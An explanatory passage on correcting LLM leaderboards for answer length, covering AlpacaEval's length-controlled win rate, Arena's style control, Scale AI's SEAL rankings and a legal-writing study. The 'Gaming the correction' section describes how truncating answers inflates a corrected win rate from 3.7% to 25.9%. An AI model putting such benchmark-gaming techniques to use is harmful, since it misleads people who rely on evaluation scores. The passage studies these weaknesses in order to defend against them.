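In percentage points, the improvement is much less consistent. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap between the concise and detailed prompts shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew from 5.4 to 6.2. The relative measure looks better partly because the correction raised these models' average win rates. The remaining gaps don't necessarily mean the correction failed, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

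The correction also raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covers 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive.

Voters on Chatbot Arena also favour longer answers, so even a clear improvement in agreement with their votes would not show that length should count for nothing. If the judge model gave length a weight of 1 and voters gave it 0.3, a corrected weight of 0 would be closer to the voters' weight, but still too low to match it. Better agreement is evidence that AlpacaEval had rewarded length too much, but it can't settle whether the voters do too.

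Models with short answers gained most from the correction. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places, while an open model whose answers were over a quarter longer than the baseline's fell 8. Dubois and colleagues think this is consistent with developers of open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias.

### Gaming the correction

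Correcting for length creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took answers by GPT-4 and cut almost all of them to a few characters, leaving an answer intact only if it was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The truncated answers lost, and the regression attributed their losses to their shortness. It then predicted a high win rate for answers of normal length, because the only examples of that length were good answers. The correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%.

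To limit this, they penalised large values of $\phi_m$, so that the regression attributes poor results first to the model's weakness and only then to length. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. They report that the penalty does not noticeably affect honest entries.

They also tested two simpler corrections. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The length-balanced win rate averages the win rate on instructions where the chatbot's answer is longer than the baseline's and the win rate on instructions where it is shorter.

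| Metric | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across the three prompts | Points gained by truncating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced win rate in effect uses two very wide length bands, one of which may be nearly empty. After the truncation, the "longer" group would contain only a few excellent answers but would still count for half the score. Anyone who averages over length bands should set a minimum number of pairs for each.

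### Leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, introduced its own correction in 2024. Its ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength $\beta$ and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length and for Markdown formatting (headers, bold text and lists). With only the length term, the model is

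$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}\right)$$

Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the lengths makes it proportional. A pair of answers with 20 and 40 tokens gets a value of 0.33, while a pair with 500 and 520 tokens gets 0.02. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. After controlling for both, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

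Arena estimates one coefficient $\gamma$ for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate $\phi_m$ for each. A shared coefficient should be harder for a single developer to manipulate, but it assumes that extra length has the same effect for every model and question.

This assumption has already caused problems. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena returned its leaderboard for search assistants to ordinary Bradley–Terry by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. Arena's *FAQ* still describes style control as a use of its ranking model. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases in a new source of votes, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

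Small corrections for length can change the order of the top models. The text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models on 22 November, and only 26 points separated first place from tenth. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 26 points means winning about 54% of comparisons.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, controls for length, Markdown and loading time on a similar leaderboard. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. It also gives each model's rank before and after the controls, with tied ranks where the difference is unclear:

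| Model | No control | Length only | Loading time only | All three controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |

Controlling for loading time, like controlling for length, can remove real differences in quality. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they associate a wait with thoroughness. But the thinking versions of Claude, which reason before they answer, also did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. Reasoning takes time, so a control for loading time may remove some of the benefit of reasoning from the scores.

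### Reversing which text is longer

Sometimes the data contain almost no cases in which the better text is shorter. In *JudgmentBench*, for example, practising lawyers compared AI-written legal work, such as client advice and summaries of court filings. The AI had written each piece to be excellent, good or intermediate, and the better piece was nearly always longer.

A length band would have suggested that length hardly mattered. The researchers split the original comparisons into four groups by the difference in word count:

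| Difference in words | Better output preferred |
|---|---|
| 3–337 | 64.0% |
| 337–595 | 67.1% |
| 596–961 | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 | 65.7% |

The overall figure was 66.9%, so restricting the analysis to the most similar lengths lowers it by only three points. The experiment with regenerated outputs had a very different result. The researchers aimed to make each weaker output longer than the excellent one by as many words as it had been shorter. Twelve of the original annotators then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The table shows how often they preferred the excellent output, and splits its original lead over 50% into a part associated with length and a remainder.

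| Excellent output compared with | Pairs | Before | After | Length part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 15.8 points | 8.6 points |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 9.6 points | 4.6 points |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 13.3 points | 7.0 points |

The split again assumes that reversing the lengths exactly reverses their effect. Length accounts for an estimated two thirds or so of the original lead, but this estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 44% to 94%.

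The two analyses may conflict because annotators respond to which output is longer, not to how much longer it is. The researchers say their results are compatible with this explanation. If it is right, a narrow band would remove very little of the effect, because the better output is still the longer one in almost every pair. AlpacaEval's length term would also fit badly, because it approaches zero smoothly as the lengths become equal.

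Alternatively, regenerating the weaker outputs may have improved them. The excellent outputs were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, so an intermediate output of 1,000 words had to grow to about 3,000. A model that writes three times as much about a legal problem will almost certainly cover more of it. The researchers therefore do not present the 13.3 points as a measure of bias.

### The case against correcting

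If better texts are longer because they contain more, comparing texts at equal length removes part of the difference in quality. Suppose every correct point takes 50 words, system A usually makes more points than system B, and a judge always prefers the answer with more points. The longer answer then always wins, and answers of equal length tie. A length band or a regression would show no difference between the systems, although A's answers are usually more complete.

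Now suppose that all the answers make the same points, that A adds more padding, and that the judge always prefers the longer answer and declares a tie when lengths are equal. Correcting for length gives the right result here and the wrong one in the first case. But the lengths and verdicts are the same in both cases, so no analysis of those alone can distinguish the two.

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a step on the path from the model to the verdict, and estimate the model's remaining effect with length held fixed. This works if nothing else makes an answer both longer and better. Their instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others, but not for a model having more to say on the subjects it knows best. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem for Arena, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer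 and better.

Each correction rests on its own assumptions, and different evidence could support them:

| Correction | Assumption | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length band | Pairs of similar length resemble the other pairs, and the small differences that remain don't matter | Similar topics and difficulty inside and outside the band, and neither system longer more often within it |
| Regression with a length term | For a given model and instruction, longer answers are not better for other reasons, and the length effect has the assumed shape | Counts of correct points or errors that don't vary with length, and enough pairs close to equal length |
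| Regenerating texts to reverse the order | The new text is as good as the old one, and shortness costs as much as length gains | The same number of correct points in both versions, and a second experiment that shortens the better text instead |

The most direct evidence comes from adding words without adding content, as in the padded answers that Soumik gave to judge models. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials of length and formatting for this reason. If padding alone raises a judge's preference, a researcher can subtract that increase rather than everything associated with length, so the score still includes the value of extra content. The researcher has to check that the padding adds no content, and the result may not apply to other judges or kinds of question.

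Without such evidence, the best reply to the objection is to publish both figures. The raw win rate measures how often people or judges preferred a model's answers as written, which matters to someone choosing a chatbot whose users will see those same answers. The corrected win rate is a prediction about answers of equal length, and it is more useful to someone who intends to set a word limit or suspects padding. If both rates put two models in the same order, the dispute about length doesn't affect that comparison. When Gemini 2.5 Pro is first on one list and fourth on the other, its position depends on how readers regard long answers.

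Publishing both takes little extra work once the votes and lengths are available. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that its ranking code is open and that it releases part of its data. The published code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, includes an example of the style-controlled ranking.

The true value doesn't have to lie between the two figures. If a model rambles when it is unsure, its long answers will often lose because they are wrong. The regression may then attribute those losses to length and raise the model's score to compensate. Publishing the length coefficient and the average length of each model's answers makes such cases easier to spot.

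A leaderboard must also choose which score to show first, and developers are likely to optimise for that one. If the judges favour padded answers, showing the raw score first encourages developers to train models to pad. Showing the length-corrected score first removes much of that incentive, but it may also give developers less reason to train models to write longer answers when a question needs them.
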